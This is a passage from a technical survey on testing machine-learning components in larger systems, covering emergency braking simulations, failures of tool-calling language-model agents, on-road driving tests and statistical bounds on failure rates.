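Only these two of the five classifiers ran during the test. The other three kept a weight of zero because they did not run, so this is not evidence that they are reliable.

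The formula requires the weights to add up to 1, but the published weights add up to 0.85 under fog, 1.05 under changes in brightness and about 0.10 under impulse noise. They may be error rates, because the paper elsewhere describes the same table as showing each network's erroneous predictions. If so, the detector would still have gone wrong most often, but 0.45 would not mean that it accounted for 45% of the blame.

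Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on three image classifiers that work side by side and vote. Its estimates of their accuracy were within two percentage points of the true values. SETA ranked the custom-built network as the least accurate, at an estimated 81.33%, but that network's true accuracy was 80.00%, slightly higher than another network's 79.84%. Because the classifiers don't pass their outputs to each other, this test couldn't show whether SETA correctly traces an error from one stage to the next.

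Chowdhury and D'Souza state that the weights show association, not cause. They suggest that future versions intervene in the system, for example by correcting one stage's output and checking whether the failure disappears.

### Searching only where the network's mistakes could matter

SETA needs many runs of the whole system to produce any result about a stage. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a method that first finds the conditions under which a mistake by the network could cause a failure, then tests the network only under those conditions.

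The main example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary car. A radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a neural network that classifies each picture as containing a car or not. If the network detects a car, the system goes into a warning mode. The two cars must never collide, for any starting speed up to 40 miles per hour and any starting distance up to 60 metres.

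Searching all possible pictures is hopeless, because a colour picture of 1,000 × 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers. Dreossi and colleagues therefore leave the pictures out at first. They simulate many combinations of speed and distance with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and then again with one that is always wrong. They compare the results:

| With the perfect classifier | With the always-wrong classifier | Conclusion |
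|---|---|---|
| Collision | Either result | Better classification would not prevent the collision |
| No collision | No collision | The classifier's answer doesn't matter here |
| No collision | Collision | A mistake could cause a collision, so search here |

They call the conditions in the last row the region of uncertainty. They then generate pictures that match these conditions, look for ones that the real network gets wrong, and run the whole system on them to see whether the car crashes.

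The generated pictures show a car on a desert road and vary in three respects: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. On 1,000 such pictures, the image classifier AlexNet tended to recognise a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. Some of these mistakes caused collisions and others didn't:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Result of the mistake |
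|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Collision |
| 27 | 45 | Collision |
| 31 | 56 | Collision |
| 24 | 35 | No collision |
| 25 | 45 | No collision |
| 28 | 50 | No collision |

A tester looking only at AlexNet's answers would have treated all six mistakes alike. The always-wrong classifier causes a collision in all six conditions, so the region of uncertainty shows only where a mistake might matter. Only the final run with the real network separates the dangerous mistakes from the harmless ones.

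For two of the collisions, Dreossi and colleagues kept the speed and distance the same but moved the other car sideways, to a position where AlexNet recognised it. The braking system then avoided a collision both times, which is good evidence that the missed recognition had caused the original collisions.

They also found that a newer network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away. The mistake didn't affect the system's behaviour, because radar covers that distance and the system ignores the classifier there.

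In a second simulator, the car braked only when its network recognised a cow on the road, so no other sensor could make up for a mistake. The network was 95% accurate on its validation images. Most of the misclassified images the search found caused the car to hit the cow.

The comparison assumes that a classifier does the most harm when it is always wrong, which may not hold in a system that reacts over time. Suppose a controller restarts a two-second countdown to braking every time the classifier's answer changes. A classifier that keeps switching between right and wrong answers could postpone braking indefinitely, even if the car would stop safely with either of the imaginary classifiers. The search would then skip a condition in which the real network can cause a crash.

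The method also suits yes-or-no answers better than estimates. TaxiNet's network outputs a distance, which can be wrong by different amounts, so the tester would have to choose the largest error to allow. The region of uncertainty would depend on that choice.

### Tracing a failed tool call to its source

The same questions arise for agents built on language models. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested models that answer a request by calling a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather. The model has to choose a tool, understand its description, fill in its arguments (for example, the city) and interpret what it returns. Each step is a stage, although one model performs them all.

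Zheng and colleagues perturbed this process at four places. On average, the seven models completed 97.9% of the unperturbed tasks. They completed 91.8% when the testers changed the names and descriptions of tools, 77.3% when the testers made the request indirect or confusing, 68.8% when they simulated problems such as timeouts, and 45.5% when they altered the tool's output. In some of the hardest cases, the altered output no longer contained enough information for a person to recover the answer, so part of the drop to 45.5% was unavoidable.

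The scoring program first labels the failure it observes. It checks, in a fixed order, whether the model made a call, whether the call's format was valid, whether the model chose the right tool, whether the arguments were complete and correct, and whether the final result was right. It then checks whether an earlier mistake could have caused the observed one, given the perturbation, and if so attributes the failure to the earliest stage that fits. For example, if testers replace a tool's name with an obscure code, the model may choose the wrong tool and fill in arguments for that tool. The arguments don't match the request, but the program attributes the failure to the choice of tool.

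The program attributed the failure to a different stage in 63.8% of failures under runtime problems and 35.2% under changed tool names and descriptions, but only 0.3% under altered outputs. Altered outputs arrive late in the process, and the models usually failed directly at interpreting them.

The tracing relies on knowing which perturbation the testers applied, and that information isn't available when an agent fails in use. This reliance also means that the stage the tracing identifies depends partly on where the failure was expected to come from.

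Zheng and colleagues therefore checked 98 failures by asking whether correcting the blamed stage would have rescued the task:

| Type of failure | Tasks rescued |
|---|---|
| One error only | 48 of 48 |
| An error that caused later errors | 23 of 28 |
| Several independent errors | 0 of 22 |
| **Total** | 71 of 98 |

The first row is almost true by definition, since correcting the only error leaves nothing wrong. The second row is better evidence that the tracing works. The third shows that naming a single source isn't enough when several things go wrong at once. The tracing has the least support for runtime problems, because none of those failures were rescued, even though the program moved the blame more often for them than for any other kind of perturbation.

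Two small experiments tested repairs on GPT-5.4 mini. The first used 30 tasks with confusing requests. Many failures looked like wrong arguments, but the program had traced them to the choice of tool. Telling the model to reason step by step about the arguments left the number of successful tasks at 21. The second used 30 tasks with changed tool names. The testers added readable names next to the obscure ones, and the number of successful tasks rose from 21 to 30.

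Both results fit the tracing, but they come from different tasks. The first shows that one repair of the arguments failed, but it doesn't show that repairing the tool choice would have worked on those tasks. In the second, the readable names largely undid the perturbation, so the improvement is unsurprising.

### When later stages recover from an early fault

Finding the first wrong stage doesn't explain why later stages failed to correct its error. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies this in chains of four language-model agents that solve arithmetic word problems. The first agent extracts the facts, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes and the fourth formats the answer. The researchers inserted a wrong step and a wrong answer into the first agent's message, then varied how many of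 the later agents saw the original problem as well as the previous agent's message.

They measured retention, the accuracy with the fault divided by the accuracy of the same chain without it. For the model Qwen3-14B on 120 problems, the results were:

| Later agents that see the problem | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy with the fault | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | about 21% | 0.368 |
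| The first one | 70.0% | about 53% | 0.762 |
| All three | 86.7% | about 60% | 0.692 |

Most of the gain came from showing the problem to the first agent after the fault. Showing it to the other two as well raised accuracy with the fault slightly, but raised accuracy without the fault more, so retention fell.

A longer prompt was not the reason. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, keeping the number of words the same, retention was only 0.221. It rose steadily as they revealed more of the words. In each case, they calculated retention by dividing accuracy by that of the fault-free chain in which all three later agents see the full problem.

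Giving each agent all the earlier messages didn't help either, because those messages contained the fault but not the original problem. The same limit applied to an extra agent that inspected the work. On Qwen3-14B, an inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no answers, while one that could see it raised accuracy by 61 percentage points. When there was no fault, adding an inspector that couldn't see the problem lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

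The agents still relied partly on the faulty message even when they saw the problem. With Phi-4, accuracy rose by another 24 points when the researchers replaced that message with meaningless text of the same length.

Part of the benefit was also unrelated to the fault. On Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to all three later agents raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault and by 30 points without it, and the 9-point difference could be chance. The original chain was poorly designed, since even without the fault it solved only 56.7% of the problems, while a single call to the same model solved 83.3%.

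The study covers 120 fixed arithmetic problems, one type of fault in one place, and four models. The fault did no detectable harm to one model, Llama-3.1-8B, so that model provides no evidence about recovery. The result still suggests checking whether later stages in other systems have their own sources of information. The emergency brake could compensate for Inception-v3's mistake at close range because the radar gave it separate information about the obstacle. A later stage that receives only the earlier stage's output has no other information to correct it with. When a tester traces a failure to an early stage, giving a later stage its own source of information may be an alternative to retraining the early one.

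### When the stages are steps of a task

Some systems, such as the robot policy GR00T N1.5, are single neural networks with no separate parts to compare. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the task instead of the software. It splits a household job, such as washing lettuce or stacking bowls in a cabinet, into two or three subgoals. A program checks the simulator's state at every moment and records each subgoal when the robot reaches it.

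They selected four tasks that the policy could usually complete and ran each from 20 starting situations. Each situation had one clean run and 12 perturbed runs, which changed either the lighting, the camera angle, the robot's starting position or the blur, at three levels each. The total was 4 × 20 × 13 = 1,040 runs. All runs for a situation shared the same scene, starting state and random seed, so only the perturbation differed.

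Two perturbations that lower the success rate equally may stop the robot at different points. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees and applying the mildest blur each lowered the success rate from 73.8% to 55.0%. Wang and colleagues looked at the cases where the clean run succeeded and the perturbed run failed. The robot failed before the first subgoal in 4 of 21 such cases (19.0%) with the turned camera and in 8 of 22 (36.4%) with the blur. With so few cases, chance could easily produce this difference.

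The evidence from stronger blur is much clearer. At the middle level, 26 of 44 such failures (59.1%) came before the first subgoal, and at the highest level all 59 did. An engineer can conclude that heavy blur prevents the robot from starting these jobs, so testing its later movements under heavy blur would reveal nothing.

The smallest camera change left the success rate exactly the same, but pairing the runs also showed that the outcome differed in 8 of the 80 pairs. Four successes became failures, and four failures became successes. In a long task, any tiny difference in the robot's first movements might change the outcome, so these changes needn't reflect a specific weakness to camera angle. The tester could find out how often outcomes change this way by repeating clean runs with different random seeds.

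Wang and colleagues warn that the first unfinished subgoal doesn't show when the failure began. For example, a robot could grip a bowl badly, lift it successfully and drop it on the way to the cabinet. The program records the lift as complete and never checks it again, so the failure appears to have started in the cabinet step.

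## Whether component tests predict failures of the whole system

In a component test on recorded data, the tester perturbs stored images or laser scans, runs one stage on them and measures how much its output changes. If the results predicted which perturbations make the whole system fail, testers could skip most system tests, which are slower and riskier. Lambertenghi and colleagues checked this by applying the same 72 camera and LiDAR perturbations to recordings and to a moving car.

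### Two driving systems on one street

The test car, a Volkswagen, ran two driving systems, one at a time. The first is a single neural network, based on the DAVE-2 design, that turns an image from the front camera into a steering command. It was trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives on the same street where the tests took place. The second, Autoware Mini, is a chain of stages. It removes the ground from each LiDAR scan, groups the remaining points into clusters, draws a box around each cluster, plans a path around the boxes and steers along it. The clustering stage follows fixed geometric rules, so the LiDAR results are about chains of stages in general, not about learned components.

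The tests had three steps:

1. *Recorded data.* The researchers perturbed a 128-second recording with 3,840 images and 640 LiDAR scans. For the camera, they measured how far each steering command moved from the command for the clean image. For LiDAR, they measured the share of clean-scan detections that survived. Mistakes that a system also makes on clean data don't count in either measure.
2. *The car's hardware.* They replayed recordings on the car's computer to time each perturbation. Five camera and 11 LiDAR perturbations were too slow for live driving, so they left these out of the next step.
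3. *The road.* They perturbed the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly blocking the lane. The camera drives used a shorter stretch with two turns.

On the road, the researchers started each perturbation at its highest severity level, five for the camera and three for LiDAR. They tried the next level down only if the car failed to complete the route. This saves many runs but can miss a failure at a lower level. For example, an effect that draws outlines over the image disturbed the steering more at lower levels on the recording, but the researchers didn't test those levels on the road because the car had completed the route at the highest.

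### How well offline errors predicted failures on the road

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the two sets of results using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two measures rank the perturbations identically and 0 if the rankings have no consistent relation. For the camera system, the average squared steering error offline correlated with the failure rate on the road at ρ = 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.64. But none of the five worst combinations of perturbation and level offline were among the five worst on the road.

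The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers made 119 live runs, about one for each combination they tested, so nearly every failure rate must be 0% or 100%. More than 30 camera combinations failed and tie for worst, so the choice of a top five is largely arbitrary. The four perturbations with the highest average offline errors were snowflakes, blended image regions, false colours and blacked-out rectangles. All four stopped the car at each of their three highest levels, so very large offline errors did predict failure.

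Smaller errors were much less informative. The table gives the average squared error over all levels and the largest single error, in turns of the steering wheel:

| Camera perturbation | Average squared error | Largest single error | Result at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 1.03 turns | Steering too erratic to start |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 0.60 turns | Completed the route |
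| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 0.36 turns | Completed the route |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 0.47 turns | Oversteered after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 0.21 turns | Collided after 96% of the route |

The high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes gradual changes in brightness, caused less offline error than raindrops by both measures. Its average error equalled that of Gaussian noise, and its largest single error was smaller. Yet of the three, only the high-pass filter led to a collision. Its offline error was also almost the same at every level, so it did not indicate that the car would complete the route at level 4 and collide at level 5.

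Offline results predicted failures even less well for LiDAR. The loss of detections correlated with the failure rate at ρ = 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61), and two of the five worst combinations were the same. Errors in the position of the detected objects had a correlation of only 0.19, with an interval that includes zero. Some individual cases differed sharply:

| LiDAR perturbation | Detections kept offline, on average | Result on the road |
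|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38% | Completed the route at the lowest level, collided at the other two |
| Random loss of points | 74% | Completed the route at the highest level |
| Fewer laser beams | 75% | Completed the route at the lowest level, collided at the other two |
| Uniform noise on detected objects | 97% | Collided at all three levels |

Computing the noise on detected objects took an average of 115 milliseconds per scan, and this delay may have contributed to the collisions. It probably doesn't fully explain them, because the car completed the route under the highest level of another perturbation, which cut regions out of the scan and took just as long to compute.

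Each combination was run only once, so any single contrast in these tables could be partly luck. The general pattern is more secure than any single row because it rests on many perturbations. The study also covers only one car and one street. It left out some perturbations because they were too slow, including two snow models that were among the three most damaging to LiDAR offline, so the LiDAR correlation lacks some of its most extreme cases.

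### Feedback through the steering

On the road, a steering error moves the car and so changes what the camera sees next, an effect missing from tests on recorded images.

A small error that persists can therefore become a large deviation. Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles is travelling at 20 km/h with its front wheels pointing 1° too far to the left. If nothing corrects the error, the car is about 0.4 metres off its path after two seconds and 1.5 metres after four. A working network would detect the drift and steer back. But the further the car drifts, the less its view resembles the training images, and a perturbation may also hide the cues that the network needs to recover.

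Large errors that alternate between left and right can also be harmless because they largely cancel out, as they did for TaxiNet. The average squared error can't distinguish them from errors of the same sizes that all point in one direction.

Whether an error causes a failure also depends on where it occurs. Failures of the camera system clustered at the start of the route, around the middle and near the end. With the high-pass filter, the car collided so late that it would have passed on a route 5% shorter. Most LiDAR collisions happened at one spot early in the route, under many kinds of perturbation. That spot may simply be difficult, and repeated drives past it without perturbations would show how often the system fails there.

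### Objects that vanish for a few frames

During live runs of the LiDAR system, Lambertenghi and colleagues also saw parked vehicles disappear from the detections and reappear shortly afterwards. They suggest that these brief gaps were enough to cause collisions, and that the flickering kept the planner from producing a stable path.

The recording contained five scans per second, and at 20 km/h a car travels 1.1 metres between scans. If the detector misses a parked car in three consecutive scans, the planner may treat its space as free while the moving car travels 3.3 metres. The average detection rate doesn't show how long such gaps last. A detector that finds a vehicle in 94 of 100 scans may have missed it in six isolated scans or in six consecutive ones, a gap of 1.2 seconds.

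In runs that the car completed, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres on average, even under the worst perturbation. The researchers didn't calculate this figure for failed runs, so it can't show what happened before a collision. Their explanation is plausible but untested. One way to test it would be to repeat the failed runs with a planner that keeps each obstacle in memory for a second after it disappears.

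### Earlier comparisons in simulators

Simulators allow more runs than a street does. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios each. A network failed the component test if its average steering error was 2.5° or more, and the system test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The two tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three networks. Adding up the results gives:

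| Component test | Car stayed within the limit | Car strayed too far | Share that strayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 44 | 150 | 77% |
| Failed | 2 | 74 | 97% |
| **Total** | 46 | 224 | 83% |

Overall, 83% of scenarios ended in a system failure. Passing the component test meant very little, since it lowered that rate only to 77%. Failing it was a more reliable sign, as 97% of the scenarios that failed the component test also ended in a system failure, though that is only 14 percentage points above the overall rate. Both exceptions were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that those cars stayed within a metre only because the road was short.

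In one scenario, the network's error was below 1° in every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate. They also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which the component test would be reliable enough to replace the system test. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule predicted agreement between the two tests correctly only 71% of the time.

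Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, dispute part of this explanation. The earlier comparison averaged the error over the whole drive, which can hide a large error just before the failure. Suppose the error is 0.5° for 57 seconds and 10° for the last three. The average is

(57 × 0.5 + 3 × 10) / 60 = 0.98°,

so the network passes a limit of 2.5° although it was badly wrong when it mattered. The correct angles also came from an autopilot that had driven its own path, so they belonged to different images from the ones the network saw.

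Stocco and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and with a simulated version of it. They used only the three seconds before each failure and took the correct angle from the most similar labelled image of the same part of the track. The two kinds of test then largely agreed, with few false alarms or missed failures. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, had instead called component tests of driving networks ineffective in production because nobody can anticipate how small errors lead to failures.

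This result shows that component errors are often visible just before a failure. The tester still needs the system test to find out when the failure happens and to collect the images that lead up to it, because a recording of normal driving doesn't include the failure or those images.

The 2025 simulator study by Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco also ran component and system tests, with 32 perturbations in total. Its component test measured how accurately SegFormer, a semantic segmentation network, labelled road images. The system test used DAVE-2 networks that controlled both steering and speed on ten roads in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Without perturbations, SegFormer scored 0.66 for overlap with the correct labels, and the cars completed every road. The table shows averages over the five severity levels:

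| Perturbation | SegFormer's score | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise lowered SegFormer's score the most but hardly affected the driving, while a change in contrast left SegFormer's score intact and stopped almost half of the Donkey Car runs. This shows that a ranking of perturbations from one network may be useless for another. It doesn't show whether a component test predicts the failures of its own system, because SegFormer wasn't part of either driving system. Snow and contrast also had different effects in the two system tests, although both used the same network design. The researchers think this is likely because the simulators model the car's movement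 differently.

Increased saturation caused 27 failures in Donkey Car, all because the car was too slow to finish within 200 seconds. A component test that measured only the steering angle could not have found this fault, which was in the speed command.

### Retraining on perturbed images

Perturbations that are poor predictors of failure can still be useful training data. In the on-road study, Lambertenghi and colleagues made one perturbed copy of each training image, with a random type and level, and trained the camera network further on the originals and copies together. They then drove the original and retrained networks on the full route under real disturbances, three times each per condition:

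| Condition | Original network: routes completed | Retrained network: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low or glaring sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Under the four disturbances, the retrained network completed all 12 of its runs and the original completed 1 of 12. The researchers alternated the two networks, so a gradual change in the weather is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The improvement also carried over from synthetic effects to real ones, although many of the synthetic effects, such as false colours, look nothing like real weather.

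The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the perturbations. The retrained network also had extra training, and it followed the road more closely even without a disturbance, with an average deviation of 1.02 metres against 1.18. A third network, trained for equally long on clean images, would have separated the two effects. The original network was fragile, failing in all three drives in the sun on the street where it was trained, so a stronger network might gain less. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true failure rate above 20%.

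The 2025 study found a smaller improvement in simulation. Retraining raised the share of roads completed from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. The share also rose in clear conditions, from 64% to 78%, and the researchers had added new roads along with the perturbations, so it is again unclear how much of the improvement came from the perturbations. Steering became less smooth in most conditions, which a test that counted only completed roads would have missed.

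### When a component test is still worth running

A component test is a good way to reject a network early. If a perturbation causes very large errors on recorded data, evidence from both the street and the simulator suggests that the whole system will probably fail too, so engineers can start on a repair without risking a car. The test can also catch training mistakes and show whether a new version performs worse on stored cases. It can include perturbations that are too slow to compute during live driving, such as the detailed snow models.

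A small offline error is not a good reason to leave a perturbation out of the system test. If the budget allows only some live runs, a tester could choose some perturbations by the size of their offline error and others at random. Ranking by offline error alone would have put the high-pass filter near the bottom of the list.

Better measures could make component tests more informative. For steering, a tester could average the signed error over every three-second window and report the worst average, to distinguish a steady pull to one side from errors that cancel out. For obstacle detection, the longest time a nearby object goes undetected is probably more useful than the share of detections kept. None of these studies tested whether such measures predict failures better, but the recordings needed to do so already exist.

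Component and system test results should differ least when a component's output doesn't affect its later inputs. For example, a network that sorts photographs of finished parts for an inspector receives the same next photograph whether its last answer was right or wrong. Errors therefore can't accumulate through feedback, and if no later stage changes the answer, the component test is close to a system test.

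## Bounding the error rate from random tests

In the road study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the retrained car completed all 12 drives under real disturbances, but 12 drives can't show that it never fails. A confidence bound gives the highest failure rate compatible with such a result. To compute one, the tester has to draw the conditions for each run at random from a known test distribution, independently of the other runs.

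### How many clean runs a bound needs

Let p be the true failure rate, and suppose that n random runs all pass. As with the chance of missing a failure region, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses a small probability δ, usually 5%, and rules out every p for which

(1 − p)^n ≤ δ.

Solving for p gives the upper bound, 1 − δ^(1/n). For δ = 5%, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

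| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the last figure as the amount of testing needed to certify software by sampling alone. Even the 3 million runs would take almost three years on one simulator if each lasted 30 seconds.

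For 12 clean drives, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. This assumes the drives are 12 random draws from one distribution, but the researchers made three drives under each of four disturbances. For the glaring sun alone, three clean drives give an upper bound of 63%.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate is 1% or more, at most 5% of 299-run tests would show no failures. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%.

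Requiring zero failures also rejects many good systems. A system with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Testers can instead decide beforehand to allow one failure in 473 runs or two in 628, and still support the same 1% bound. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for planning such tests. It takes about 3,100 runs to have a 5% chance of rejecting this system and a 5% chance of accepting one that fails 1% of the time.

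### When some of the runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the tester can compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate. The upper end is the rate at which 2.5% of repeated n-run tests would have k or fewer failures, and the lower end is the rate at which 2.5% would have k or more. In the TaxiNet tests, the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of about 4,000 runs, which gives an interval from about 8.2% to 10.0%.

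With no failures, the upper end of this interval is slightly higher than the bound in the previous section, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one. For 1,000 runs, the upper end is 0.37% instead of 0.30%.

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval to evaluate control policies that learned by trial and error. It rejects the usual approximations because they are unreliable when the failure rate is close to 0 or 1. The most common one, at 95% confidence, is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate over n runs. After ten runs without a failure, this gives 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that the system can't fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true failure rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, for any number of runs.

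Some results aren't simply passes or failures. A tester might record the share of pedestrians detected in each run, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality covers any such score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent runs differs from the true average by no more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Hoeffding's inequality works for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable one. For 4,000 runs, ε is 2.1 percentage points, and the interval around TaxiNet's 9.1% runs from 7.0% to 11.2%, more than twice as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval. The disadvantage is greater when failures are rare. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 15,000 clean runs instead of 299, so there is no reason to use it for a plain count of failures.

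A third method bounds the size of a deviation. In 59 random runs, the largest result exceeds the 95th percentile of all possible results with probability 1 − 0.95^59, or 95.2%. If an aircraft strays by at most 1.1 metres in 59 random runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it stays within 1.1 metres in at least 95% of runs. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) applies this rule to simulated devices with randomly varied properties. The paper notes that limiting how often large errors occur doesn't limit their size, and reports that a targeted search found worse errors than the random tests did.

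### How a test can break the assumptions

A full grid is not a random sample, even if it contains many runs. For example, the grid of 15,625 clean runs missed the failures between 0.54 and 0.60. Applying the formula to these runs would give an upper bound of 0.02%, but the true failure rate for uniform random draws is 6%.

Guided search breaks the assumption in a different way, since each result influences the choice of the next test. The share of tests that fail depends on where the search samples, so a Clopper–Pearson interval would put narrow limits around a misleading figure. A search that finds no failures doesn't support a bound either, because it may have concentrated its tests in a harmless part of the parameter space.

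Frames from one video are not independent draws, because neighbouring pictures show almost the same scene. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) studies repeated answers from language models, but its formula applies to any set of pass/fail results in which every pair has the same correlation ρ. Such a set estimates the failure rate about as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.1, the 600 frames of a 30-second drive are worth about ten independent ones, and even an endless video would be worth no more than ten. Real frames are more alike when they are close together, so this is only a rough guide.

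Counting each drive as one run is safer. Five drives without a failure then support only an upper bound of 45% on the share of drives with a failure. If each of their 3,000 frames were counted as a run instead, they would seem to support a failure rate below 0.1% per frame.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes uncertainty about the correlation between tests in its calculation. In its example of road tests for a self-driving car, one more failure greatly increases the number of runs needed. Under some of the starting assumptions it considers, no number of runs gives any confidence in the bound.

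Choosing when to stop based on the results can also invalidate a bound. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 299 runs. Suppose the tester starts again after every failure, without changing the system, and reports only the first series of 299 passes. The chance of getting such a series within 20 attempts is about 64%, and any system that passes some runs will produce one given enough attempts.

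The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand and report all of them. If runs are expensive, the tester can use a method designed for early stopping. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two robot policies this way. The evaluator chooses the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, and a rule determines after each pair of trials whether to continue. *AnyRank* (2026) extends early stopping to ranking several policies, and warns that stopping early without a correction produces more false positives.

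Other methods produce an anytime-valid bound, which holds for every number of runs at once. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses one so that the tester may stop by any rule. Such bounds are less precise, so for 4,000 runs, an anytime-valid version of Hoeffding's inequality gives TaxiNet a wider interval, from 5.2% to 13.0%. More efficient versions widen the interval less, but the tester must still count the runs made before a restart.

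Repairing and retesting a system many times raises a similar problem, because each new version has another chance to pass by luck. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* sets a separate error level for each successive test. For example, a tester could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and halve it for each later version, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

### Bounding many conditions at once

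Engineers usually want to know where a system is reliable, so they divide the runs by condition. Thirty clean runs in one condition give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If a test covers 100 conditions with 30 clean runs in each, the tester can't be equally confident that the failure rate is below 9.5% in all of them, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. On average, as many as five of the 100 bounds may be wrong.

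To be 95% confident in all 100 bounds together, the tester divides the permitted error by the number of conditions. This is the Bonferroni correction. Each condition gets δ = 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and the bound becomes

1 − 0.0005^(1/30) = 22%.

The chance that at least one bound is wrong is now no more than 100 × 0.0005, or 5%, even if the results in different conditions are correlated. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* makes the same correction for 120 models. If 1,000 runs produce no excessive errors, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is 0.37% for a single model, but 0.78% if the bounds must hold for all 120 models at once.

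The correction is less of a burden when the tester can add runs. Supporting a 1% bound takes 299 clean runs for one condition and 757 per condition for 100 conditions jointly. Testing the 100 conditions separately adds more, because it multiplies the 757 runs by 100, for a total of 75,700.

The same correction applies if the tester looks at all 100 conditions and reports only the best one. A clean result may be due to luck, and the chance of finding at least one such lucky result grows with the number of conditions examined.

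### A bound for one mix of conditions

A random test bounds the failure rate for the test distribution, which may differ from the operating distribution. Suppose a system fails in 20% of foggy runs and 0.1% of all others. If 10% of runs are foggy, the overall failure rate is

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 2.09%.

If only 1% are foggy, it is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.30%.

When there is fog 1% of the time, the system has a 41% chance of passing 299 random runs. If it passes, the tester could correctly report a failure rate below 1% for that mix of conditions. At a harbour with fog 10% of the time, the same system would fail in more than 2% of runs.

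Wiesbrock gives the example of a network that recognises cats better than dogs. Two testers measure accuracies of 94% and 86%, because one tests mostly on cats and the other mostly on dogs. Both could have obtained the network's accuracy for Germany, 90.7%, by weighting their separate results for cats and dogs by the proportions of cats and dogs there.

This reweighting also works for failure rates. The tester multiplies the rate in each condition by that condition's probability in use and adds the products. However, reweighting can't make up for missing data. Suppose only ten of 1,000 runs are in fog, and two of those ten fail. For a place with 10% fog, the estimate is again about 2%. But the 95% interval for two failures in ten runs is 2.5% to 56%, so fog alone could contribute between 0.25 and 5.6 percentage points. If no runs were in fog, the tester would have no failure rate for fog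 to reweight, and the same is true of disturbances outside the parameter space.

The test and operating distributions can also differ because the simulator's images differ from real ones. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) examines networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. The researchers gave each estimate a region of possible values, calibrated on 1,000 synthetic images to contain the true value 90% of the time. The regions contained it 87.7% to 91.4% of the time on new synthetic images, but far less than 90% of the time on two sets of real images. More synthetic images would not have fixed this shortfall, because the calibration was already accurate for the simulator.

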